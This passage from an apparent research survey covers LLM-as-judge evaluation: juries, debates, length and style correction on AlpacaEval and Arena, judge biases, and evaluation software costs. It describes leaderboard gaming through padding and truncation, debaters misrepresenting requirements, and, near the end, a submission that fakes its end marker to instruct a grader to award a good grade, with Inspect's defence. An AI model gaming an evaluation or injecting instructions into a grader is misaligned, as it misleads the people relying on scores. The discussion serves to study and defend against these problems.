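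The other measure, total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all the judge's preferences to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever order each pair is shown in. Its two verdicts on each pair agree, so its IPI is 0, but no ranking fits all three preferences. Both verdicts on one pair would have to change, so its TOV is 2.

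In practice the two measures overlap heavily. Every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, so TOV is at least 15 × IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, that minimum was 1.08 on easy questions and the actual TOV was 1.09, so circular preferences added almost nothing.

The table gives the IPI for juries and debates, where lower is better. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the responses. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six responses, so they differed less.

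| Comparison | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three strong judges → their jury | 0.072 → 0.067 | 0.250 → 0.245 |
| Best of three weaker judges → their jury | 0.133 → 0.116 | 0.415 → 0.400 |
| Qwen3-4B alone → debate | 0.129 → 0.334 | 0.386 → 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B alone → debate | 0.180 → 0.261 | 0.649 → 0.518 |

The debates followed ChatEval's design, with copies of one model playing a critic, a psychologist and a scientist. They helped only Qwen3-30B on hard questions, and even that result is doubtful. The model's IPI without debate was 0.649 in this comparison but 0.413 on the same questions in Feng and colleagues' main results. Measured against 0.413, debate made the model less consistent. Feng and colleagues also tried a single round, a different persona and simultaneous speaking, and every version did worse than no debate. The juries had an advantage besides independence, since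 they combined different models while each debate used only one.

Judges did better with rubrics they wrote themselves. Using one rubric for all 15 pairs lowered IPI on hard questions by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues infer that judges otherwise change their standards from pair to pair, which they call situational preference. More reasoning also made gpt-oss-120b more consistent.

Like repeatability, a good SAGE score doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that called every pair a tie would score a perfect 0 on both measures. Among the 13 judges, the more consistent ones tended to make fewer errors on labelled questions, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between IPI and errors. But this compares different models, so it doesn't show that a procedure that makes one model less consistent also makes it less accurate.

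### Strict and lenient judges

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with people directly in *Beyond Consensus*, which shares its title with the 2025 paper on minority vetoes. They used 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries with human scores from 1 to 5. In the main debate, one copy of a model acted as a strict judge and another as a lenient one. Each scored a text alone, then read the other's scores and reasons and revised its own over four rounds. The verdict was the average of their final scores.

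The table shows averages for six models. Error is the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance from the human score. Correlation is the rank correlation with the human scores.

| Procedure | Essays: error | Essays: correlation | Summaries: error | Summaries: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
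| Debate, strict and lenient | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Debate, neutral roles | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |

The strict judge influenced the debate's scores more than the lenient judge did. People gave the essays an average of 3.49. Alone, the strict judge gave an average of 2.73 and the lenient judge 3.57, so simply averaging the two would give 3.15. After the debate, the average was 2.90, closer to the strict judge's average than to the lenient judge's, perhaps because it is easier to point to a fault in an essay than to show that the fault doesn't matter.

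Replacing the strict and lenient roles with neutral ones removed about 70% of the added error on essays and nearly all of it on summaries. Song and colleagues conclude that the roles caused most of the damage, but their correlations for essays fit this conclusion less well. A strict judge working alone ranked the essays almost as well as an ordinary judge, while two neutral judges who debated ranked them worse. Neutral roles recovered only about a third of the correlation lost in the strict–lenient debate. The strict role seems mainly to lower the scores, while the debate itself can make the ranking less accurate.

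This disturbance varied by model. Nearly all the loss of correlation in neutral debates about essays came from the two smaller Gemma models. Qwen3.5-27B's error fell when it debated in neutral roles, from 0.938 to 0.864 on essays and from 0.799 to 0.734 on summaries. Gemma 3 27B's error barely changed in the strict–lenient debate on essays.

The size of the error also depends on how generous the human graders were. A lenient judge alone had a lower error than the ordinary single judge (0.582 on essays and 0.498 on summaries), although its scores correlated slightly less well with human scores. The human scores in both datasets were fairly high, and the lenient judge's scores were closer to them. With harsher human graders, a strict judge might have had the smaller error.

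Song and colleagues also tested whether the judges were anchoring on each other's scores by hiding the scores and showing only the reasons. The judges ended 0.39 points apart on essays instead of 0.18, and the error against human scores rose from 0.935 to 1.040. Agreement could still be misleading. The two Qwen3.5-9B judges began a full point apart on essays and were within 0.1 after one round, but they settled far below the human scores.

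### How much conformity explains

These results suggest that models may simply give in to each other. Wu, Li and Li (2025) looked for this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, using logic puzzles in which every argument can be checked. The players in each puzzle are knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. Teams of models proposed a role for each player, debated each player's role in turn, and could then revise their answers.

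A model that started a round in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in only 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute the low correction rates to majority pressure. But a model in a wrong majority has already chosen the wrong answer, so a weak reasoner might have kept it even if no other model had agreed with it.

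Despite these failures, debate raised the models' average accuracy from 35% to 77% on four-player puzzles and from 23% to 45% on eight-player puzzles. The models also reconsidered each player during the debate, which might have helped even without the other models' arguments. Still, a sound argument has a good chance of winning on this task because the other models can check it against the players' statements. Wu and colleagues found that the models rarely overturned a wrong majority, but doing so had the strongest positive link with final accuracy.

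Qian's results suggest little conformity, at least on questions of opinion. Committees of two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, debated 50 political and social questions with no correct answer. The models reported strong agreement with each other in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet their final answer matched their first in at least 92% of comparisons. A debate transcript can therefore show strong agreement or conflict even when almost no model changes its position. Judges could still be easier to sway, because models may hold political opinions more firmly than opinions about two chatbot responses.

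Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence about judging. In one of their debate formats, two models that disagreed about whether a response contained an error tried to reach a consensus. The verdict they agreed on had little to do with which model was right. A strong model paired with a weaker one sometimes gave up a correct verdict, and the pair's performance tended towards the average of the two models' performance.

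Conformity can't explain the other failures, though. Chen and colleagues assigned the debaters opposite positions, so neither could give in, and a judge decided between them. This competitive format did far worse than seeking consensus.

### Competing and cooperating

The table compares the formats on the same error-detection tasks. If a format needs a judge, the first model in each pair also fills that role. In the collaborative format, which Chen and colleagues designed, each debater adds evidence the other missed, admits when the other is right and points out possible weaknesses in its own case. A program checks that the debaters' quotations appear in the text. The models debate only when their initial answers differ.

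| Models | Better model alone | Vote | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 70.1 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |

The scores are F2, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, with recall *R*, the share of faulty responses that the method flags:

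F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives recall more weight, so a missed error lowers the score more than a false alarm does. Competitive debate sharply reduced recall, meaning that judges let many faulty responses through. One debater always has to argue for the wrong side, and in the transcripts these debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. The score also depended on the judge. With the same two models, competitive debate scored 80.2 when Llama judged and 56.4 when GPT-4o-mini did.

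Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple game. A debater that gains only by persuading the judge has the same reason to sound convincing whether it is right or wrong, so in the worst case its messages carry no information about the answer. This result is compatible with the successes that Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues reported. When debaters can quote an article that the judge hasn't seen, a competitive argument may still contain useful evidence.

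The high scores should be read with some caution because F2 only lightly penalizes a method that flags too much. If half the responses contained errors, flagging all of them would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F2 of 83. The collapse in competitive debate's scores is too large to dismiss, but a lead of two or three points could partly come from flagging more responses. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the collaborative format averaged 83.5, the consensus format 82.1 and GPT-4o-mini alone 81.0. Even collaboration did worse than the better model alone when the partner was much weaker, as in the last row of the table.

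Cooperation seems to suit error detection because the debaters can point to something specific, such as a requirement that the response ignored. They have less to check in an essay score, because a strict judge can always find something to criticise and no fact settles how many points to deduct for it. This may be why debate helped with logic puzzles and, in the right format, with finding errors, but usually made essay scoring worse.

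D3's advocates also compete, yet Harrasse and colleagues report large gains. Their jurors chose between two responses that could both have strengths, whereas Chen and colleagues' judge had to decide whether an error existed. D3 also ended with five separate votes, so an argument that misled one juror didn't necessarily decide the verdict. Its ablation suggests those votes contributed more than the arguments did.

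The fairest comparison for any debate is therefore with a vote that uses the same number of model calls. Chen and colleagues did this by sampling both models repeatedly and combining their answers. The vote's average F2 levelled off at about 82 by 28 calls, below the collaborative debate's score. Even the simple two-model vote beat the competitive debate for every pair of models in the table.

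## Correcting scores for length and formatting

Length control corrects the win rate calculated from judges' verdicts without changing the verdicts, whereas rubrics, juries and debates change how judges reach them. Its best-known use is on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which developers could raise a model's score by making its responses longer.

### How AlpacaEval rewarded length

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions similar to those that people give chatbots. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to every instruction. A judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two responses in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. A model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline has a win rate of 50% against itself.

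AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the responses, which cancels position bias in the average. It did not correct for length at first, because people in its data also tended to prefer longer responses. But once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a model's win rate changes when it is prompted for longer or shorter answers. They told models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 64.3% when it gave detailed responses and 22.9% when it gave concise ones. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7% with its ordinary responses to 24.4% with detailed ones, higher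 than GPT-4 Turbo's with concise ones.

### The regression, term by term

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. To do this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, positive numbers become more than 50%, and negative numbers become less. For a tested model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the regression is

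P(m beats b) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

model = θ_m − θ_b

length = φ × tanh(d / σ)

instruction = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The model term measures how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline overall.

In the length term, *d* is the length of the model's response minus that of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. It is positive if longer responses win more often and negative if shorter ones do, so the method doesn't assume that judges favor longer responses.

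The tanh function models the diminishing returns of extra length. It is 0 when the lengths are equal, 0.76 when the response is one standard deviation longer and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer, and it never reaches 1. A few extra paragraphs can therefore matter a lot, but a response that is already very long gains almost nothing from more padding. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), swapping the model and the baseline turns a win rate of 60% into 40%, as it should.

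The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. The number γ_x measures how difficult instruction *x* is for the baseline, and the ψ values measure how much this difficulty matters for each model. Without this term, the regression could confuse the effects of length and task. For example, a model might write its longest responses to coding questions and win most of those comparisons because the baseline is bad at coding.

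Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

If the responses had been equally long, *d* would be 0 and the length term would disappear. The corrected win rate is therefore the average, over all instructions, of

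logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

As a simple example without the instruction term, suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and every response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the two terms sum to 0.21 and the win rate is logistic(0.21), or 55%. At equal length, the length term is zero and the regression predicts a win rate of logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

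If the responses were three standard deviations longer, the uncorrected win rate would rise only to 60%, compared with 88% without tanh. The corrected win rate would be 40% with or without tanh.

### How well the correction worked

The table shows win rates, in percent, before and after the correction for five of the models that Dubois and colleagues prompted to be concise or detailed.

| Model | Concise responses | Ordinary responses | Detailed responses |
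|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's from 11 points to less than one. It had less effect on the other models. GPT-4's range shrank from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. But the corrected win rates are higher overall, so the remaining gaps are proportionally smaller. Claude 2.1's detailed responses scored 2.7 times as high as its concise ones before the correction and 1.7 times as high after it. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because a concise response can leave out something useful.

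The correction also changed the leaderboard. GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose responses were a little over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. An open model based on Mistral, with responses more than twice as long as GPT-4's, led it by 34.9% to 15.8% before the correction and was practically tied with it at about 30% afterward. Dubois and colleagues note that the largest drops were among open models trained on preference data, as one would expect if their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward length.

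The judge's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the length correction, though the improvement could partly be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking was not corrected for length at the time, and its voters also tended to choose longer responses. The correction probably brought the judge closer to these voters because the judge had rewarded length even more than they did.

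### Guarding against deliberate truncation

A length correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could keep the responses that clearly beat baseline responses of similar length and cut all the others down to a few characters. The model would lose almost every comparison with a shortened response. A simple regression would attribute these losses to length and predict that the model would win if its responses were longer.

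Dubois and colleagues tested whether truncating GPT-4's responses could exploit the length correction. The truncated responses had a raw win rate of only 3.7%, but a correction without a safeguard raised it to 25.9%. Their safeguard is a small penalty on the length coefficient φ when they fit the regression, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and use length only to explain what is left. The penalty reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2% and hardly affected models that weren't exploiting the correction.

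The safeguard is only partial, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw win rate. But this version of the trick wouldn't have helped, because the unmanipulated GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard all had corrected win rates of at least 30%.

Two simpler corrections had different weaknesses. A length-balanced win rate averages the win rate when the model's response is longer than the baseline's and the win rate when it is shorter. Truncation raised this score by 40.8 points, probably because the few long responses that remained were all good and counted for half the total. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Truncation raised this score by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. However, it varied more than the regression when models were told to be concise or detailed, and its correlation with Arena was slightly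 lower, at 0.96. It also doesn't behave like a win rate, because swapping the model and the baseline doesn't give 100% minus the original score.

### Style control on Arena

Human votes can be corrected in much the same way. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control for Chatbot Arena, which this research group ran at the time. The method extends the Bradley–Terry model. If we write each system's strength *s* as e^β, the probability that system A beats system B is logistic(β_A − β_B). Style control adds a term for each style feature:

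P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The features *z* compare the two responses' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ measures how much its feature affects the votes. The corrected leaderboard ranks systems by β alone, as if the responses had the same style.

Each feature starts as a relative difference, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), which LMSYS then normalises. Twenty extra tokens are hardly noticeable when the responses have 500 and 520 tokens, and the relative difference is 0.02, but it rises to 0.33 when they have 20 and 40 tokens.

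AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Arena fits one set of style coefficients for all models. Arena's approach should make it harder to cheat by truncating responses, because one model's responses have little influence on coefficients fitted to all the votes. But it assumes that extra length is worth the same whichever model wrote it, so a model whose long responses are unusually informative would lose as much credit as one that pads.

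Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised features have a standard deviation of one, a response that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal opponent wins 56% of the time, while a response with one standard deviation more lists wins only 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because responses with lists also tend to be long.

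Correcting for both length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Formatting mattered more than length for Opus, since correcting only for length moved it to 14th and correcting only for formatting moved it to 8th. Even features with small coefficients can change the order when many systems have similar scores.

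The site is now called Arena, and its ratings still include style control. Arena's *FAQ* gives style control as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model, which is easy to extend with extra features. The company has released the code for its style-controlled leaderboards in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients, which estimate how much style influences votes, were fairly stable over time, including in votes from April to July 2025.

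According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for search systems went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings by default in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently. This suggests that style control was already the default on at least some other leaderboards.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that start in the middle of a normal chat. In these votes, people favoured the response on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a feature for each bias to its ratings for text, images, search and documents.

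### When the extra length is useful

The main objection to length control is that a response may be longer because it contains more of what the reader needs. In the worked example, the correction lowered the win rate from 55% to 40%. That is fairer if the extra length was filler, but the original 55% was fairer if it consisted of necessary steps and warnings. The regression uses only the length of the responses, so it gives 40% in both cases.

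Judges sometimes prefer longer responses for good reasons. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length. The complete answer won 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the judge. These verdicts were right, but a length-control regression would count them as evidence that length wins comparisons, and the correction would remove some of what the complete answers had added to the score.

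LMSYS acknowledges the same problem with style control. A response that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, and ordinary votes can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. A randomised experiment could separate them by changing the length or formatting of responses while keeping the content the same. LMSYS said it hoped to run such experiments.

The correction estimates how a model would score if its responses matched the baseline's length, but nobody has read such responses. A model that had to match that length might cut repetition, or it might cut the most useful part of the answer. The experiment with concise prompts provides a partial check because the model does write less. GPT-4 Turbo's concise responses had a corrected win rate of 41.9%, not 50%. Either the correction was too weak or the shorter responses were worse, and we can't tell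 which from the win rates alone.

The estimate is also less reliable when a model's responses are nearly always much longer than the baseline's. In that case, tanh is close to 1 for every instruction, so the data can only determine the sum of the model term and φ. For example, a model term of −0.4 with a φ of 0.8 predicts the same verdicts as a model term of 0.3 with a φ of 0.1, but the corrected win rates are 40% and 57%. The penalty that protects against truncation favours the smaller φ, so it could leave much of a consistently wordy model's length advantage uncorrected.

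Whether to correct a score depends on what it is for. A company that wants to predict which chatbot its users will choose may want to keep the effect of length, since users who like long responses will presumably continue to like them. A researcher who wants to compare the substance of the responses has more reason to remove it. Publishing both scores, as LMSYS did, lets readers see how much a model's rank depends on style.

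Length control also can't correct an individual verdict. Once the length term is set to zero, the predicted probability depends on the model and the instruction, not the particular response. If the judge chose a padded response over a better short one, that verdict remains wrong even if the model's average becomes more accurate. The method therefore suits leaderboards but doesn't help someone who wants a judge to pick the better of two drafts.

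Finally, a regression corrects only for features that someone has noticed and measured. AlpacaEval's correction covers length but not formatting, although Dubois and colleagues note that other features could be added the same way. Later leaderboards have added some. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative a response sounds, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* includes the time a response takes to load. Citation formatting, which misled judges in the experiment by Zhao, Wang and Chen, would be easy to count, but a confident tone would be harder to measure.

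### How large the biases are now

Two recent studies reach very different conclusions about verbosity bias. Norman and colleagues found that it was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, and they suggest that evaluators no longer need to focus on it in standard pairwise comparisons. Soumik found scores from −0.12 to +0.44, with positive numbers indicating a preference for longer responses. All five of Soumik's judges also appear in the larger study:

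| Judge | Verbosity bias, Norman and colleagues | Verbosity bias, Soumik | Style bias, Soumik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The difference in measures explains little of this gap. Norman and colleagues report the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length, while Soumik subtracts the share of verdicts for the shorter response from the share for the longer one. The two measures would be about the same on a balanced set of pairs with no ties and the same length difference in every pair.

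The tests themselves explain more, because Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench pairs, in which responses differ in many ways besides length. One long response may be more complete, while another may ramble or contain more errors, and these effects can cancel out. When one response is clearly better, it will also usually win whatever its length. A judge that relies on length only in close cases could therefore show a small correlation between length and verdicts.

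Soumik instead built 50 pairs in which one response was meant to elaborate on the other without adding new facts. The shorter responses averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. Because the responses in each pair differ so little in content, a preference for length has much more influence on the verdict. These pairs are a better test of whether a judge rewards padding, but they exaggerate how often padding would decide an ordinary comparison.

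The correlations in Norman and colleagues' study are still surprisingly low. Arena's voters chose longer responses more often, whether for their length or their content. If the people who labelled MT-Bench did the same, judges that usually agreed with them should show some of the same tendency. The low correlations might be partly due to the position swap. The study showed each pair in both orders, and if the calculation didn't reverse the length difference when the responses were swapped, any effect of length would cancel out. Even if the calculation was correct, a low correlation on ordinary pairs doesn't prove that a judge would resist deliberate padding.

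Soumik's figures are uncertain too. With 50 pairs, chance can shift a score by as much as 0.28 in either direction. The results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to dismiss as chance, but Claude's −0.12 doesn't establish a preference for short responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs, and in 16 of them its "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Some of the elaboration may also have been helpful, in which case preferring it would not be a bias.

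The bias can also change with the prompt. When Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before its verdict, its bias score went from −0.04 to +0.26. Evaluators would therefore need to test the exact combination of judge and prompt they plan to use. Soumik ran the judges between April and June 2025, so newer models may behave differently, but the more recent Gemini 3 Flash still missed most of the overlong responses in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests.

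Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges. Soumik compared 50 pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other in plain prose. Each pair appeared in both orders, so position can't explain the result. The style bias ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

People may also find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions in 30 of these pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time, which corresponds to a score of only 0.14. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Two people are a very small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But even if people's true preference for Markdown were 70%, near the top of the margin of error, both Gemini models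 and Claude would still be well above it.

The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose Markdown for questions about maths and reasoning, where headings and lists may help the reader. For creative writing, Gemini's bias fell to 0.25 and Claude's to zero, and GPT-4o preferred plain prose.

These results suggest that a correction designed for human votes may not suit an LLM judge. Formatting had little effect on Arena's voters once LMSYS accounted for length, but most of Soumik's judges strongly preferred formatted answers even when the content was the same. Correcting only for length, as AlpacaEval does, would still let a model gain from headings and bullet points that add few words.

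## Combining methods, and what they cost

Length control works on verdicts that an evaluator already has, so it needs no extra model calls. Judging criteria separately, using juries and running debates all add calls, and evaluators often combine these methods, for example by sending each criterion of a rubric to several judges. Evaluation software makes them easy to combine, but its default settings determine how votes count, which can change the result.

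### How evaluation software chains the designs

Autorubric, the rubric software by Rao and Callison-Burch, sends every criterion to every judge in a separate call, so *N* judges and *M* criteria require N × M calls per response. It uses one judge by default. With several judges, it combines their verdicts on each criterion, using a majority vote for yes-or-no criteria and an average for ordered levels. It then applies the weights and returns a score between 0 and 1, with a verdict and a short explanation for each criterion.

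Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Model Grading* describes a simpler default, in which one model reads the question, the answer and a grading criterion, then returns C for correct or I for incorrect. If the user doesn't choose a grader, the model under evaluation grades its own answers.

Users can also name several graders, in which case a grade wins only if more than half of them return it. Suppose one of three graders returns C, another returns I, and the parser can't read the third. Neither grade has two votes, so Inspect leaves the response unscored and excludes it from the average. If 300 of 500 responses are correct, 150 are incorrect and 50 are unscored, the reported accuracy is 67% (300 of 450) rather than 60% (300 of 500). Inspect saves the individual votes, so an evaluator can check how often this happened.

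Other software has different defaults. According to Microsoft's *Grader* documentation, a panel averages its judges' scores unless the user asks for a majority vote. The same judges could therefore pass a response in one package and fail it in another.

DeepEval, an evaluation library, includes a version of G-Eval, the method by Liu and colleagues that weights each possible score by its probability. This version returns a score between 0 and 1 with a reason, and by default a response passes if it scores at least 0.5. DeepEval's *DAG (Deep Acyclic Graph)* describes an alternative for rubrics with strict rules, where the user arranges questions in a decision graph. A graph for evaluating reports might first check whether all the required headings are present. If any are missing, the report scores 0 and the evaluation ends. Otherwise, the graph can check the order of the headings or use G-Eval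 to score the writing. Fixed scores range from 0 to 10, and DeepEval divides them by ten. The user decides how each answer affects the score, but a language model still answers the questions, so the score can vary between runs.

For longer chains, *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) presents a library of units that users connect in layers. One unit might judge a response, another might generate an argument for it, and a third might combine several verdicts. The result depends on the last unit in the chain. A judge unit returns a value from the user's chosen scale and doesn't use token probabilities unless the user adds a step to extract them.

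One of Kalra and Tang's chains detects factual errors in answers to experts' questions. A judge gives a verdict with an explanation, and a second call checks both. The chain runs this pair three times and combines the results, making six calls per answer. With GPT-4o in every role, it reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for GPT-4o on a public leaderboard. They did not test six ordinary judge calls with the same prompt, so the gain could come from the checking, the repetition or the prompt.

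The documentation is also inconsistent about the chain's last step. Kalra and Tang say the unit takes the maximum value, while Haize Labs, the company behind the library, says in its introduction, *Verdict*, that the unit takes a vote for the most popular one. Given scores of 2, 2 and 5, the first method would return 5 and the second would return 2.

### Voting before or after adding up

When a jury applies a rubric, the evaluator can combine the judges' verdicts on each criterion and then calculate a score, as Autorubric does. Alternatively, each judge can reach its own pass or fail, and the jury can vote on those. Suppose three criteria have equal weight and a response needs a score of 0.8 to pass:

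| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | met | met | unmet | 0.67 |
| Judge B | met | unmet | met | 0.67 |
| Judge C | unmet | met | met | 0.67 |
| Majority | met | met | met | 1.00 |

The response passes with a perfect score if the jury votes on each criterion first, but all three judges fail it if each adds up its own scores first. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it also arises in courts with several judges.

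The paradox arises because majority votes and pass marks discard information about how close a result was. Averaging keeps that information, so the nine verdicts average 0.67 whether the evaluator averages first by criterion or by judge.

Having judges vote on each criterion before combining the results into a verdict can correct scattered mistakes. Suppose a response meets all 12 criteria of a rubric, as it must to pass. If three judges are each 90% accurate on every criterion and their errors are independent, a majority vote is 97.2% accurate on each criterion. The response then passes 0.972^12 of the time, or 71%. A single judge would pass it only 28% of the time, and a majority of the three judges' final verdicts would pass it 19% of the time. However, voting on each criterion first also passes more faulty responses. A response that fails one criterion would pass 2% of the time, compared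 with 0.3% when the judges vote only on the final verdict. Correlated errors would reduce the benefit of voting first, because the judges would outvote fewer of each other's mistakes.

The position swap raises the same question. Suppose one judge always prefers response A, another always picks the response shown first, and a third always picks the one shown second. If the evaluator applies the swap to each judge separately, the verdicts are A, tie and tie, so the majority verdict is a tie. If the evaluator instead takes the jury's majority vote in each order and then compares the two results, A wins two to one both times, so the final verdict is A.

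### Counting the calls

The number of calls multiplies as an evaluator combines designs. These are the totals for 500 responses, or 500 pairs of responses when the evaluator uses a position swap:

| Procedure | Calls |
|---|---|
| One judge, one call per item | 500 |
| One judge, 12 separate criteria | 6,000 |
| Three judges, 12 separate criteria | 18,000 |
| The same with a position swap | 36,000 |
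| Three judges, 12 criteria, two rounds of debate | 54,000 |
| The same with a position swap | 108,000 |

The debate figures assume that each judge gives its own verdict on a criterion and then revises it twice after reading the others' arguments, so each judge makes three calls instead of one.

The price depends on the judge and the length of the text. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash made 819 decisions about short chemistry answers for $0.51. At that rate, 18,000 calls would cost about $11. In their test on research reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost five to six times as much as Gemini 3 Flash.

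Checking each criterion in a separate call can use far more tokens when responses are long, because every call includes the whole response. The coding-agent records in RuVerBench averaged 49,400 tokens, so checking 12 criteria separately would require the judge to process about 593,000 tokens per record. Debate also increases the number of tokens per call, because each round adds arguments that the judges must read in the next one.

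### Reducing the bill

Caching can lower the cost in two ways. With prompt caching, a model provider processes the start of a prompt once and charges less when later prompts begin with the same text. This helps when the judge scores each criterion in a separate call, as long as the response comes before the criterion in the prompt. Response caching saves the judge's answers and reuses them when an evaluator repeats a request exactly. Autorubric supports response caching, which helps when a run stops halfway or when only some responses have changed.

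A submission could include text that imitates the marker for its own end, followed by instructions to give it a good grade. To prevent this, Inspect's default prompts put a new random code in the real markers for each request. This makes every prompt different, so Inspect can't cache the grader's answers and reuse them.

An evaluator can also skip calls that couldn't affect the verdict. When three judges decide a yes-or-no criterion by majority vote, the third vote is needed only if the first two judges disagree. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 78.5% of the criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's test on research reports. At that rate, for 500 responses with 12 criteria each, the first two judges would make 12,000 calls and the third would make only 1,290. The total falls from 18,000 to 13,290 without changing any majority verdict.

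Rao and Callison-Burch suggest saving more by adding judges only when the first one has low confidence. If that happened on 10% of the criteria, the total would be 7,200 calls. However, the other judges would not be run on criteria where the first judge was confident but wrong.

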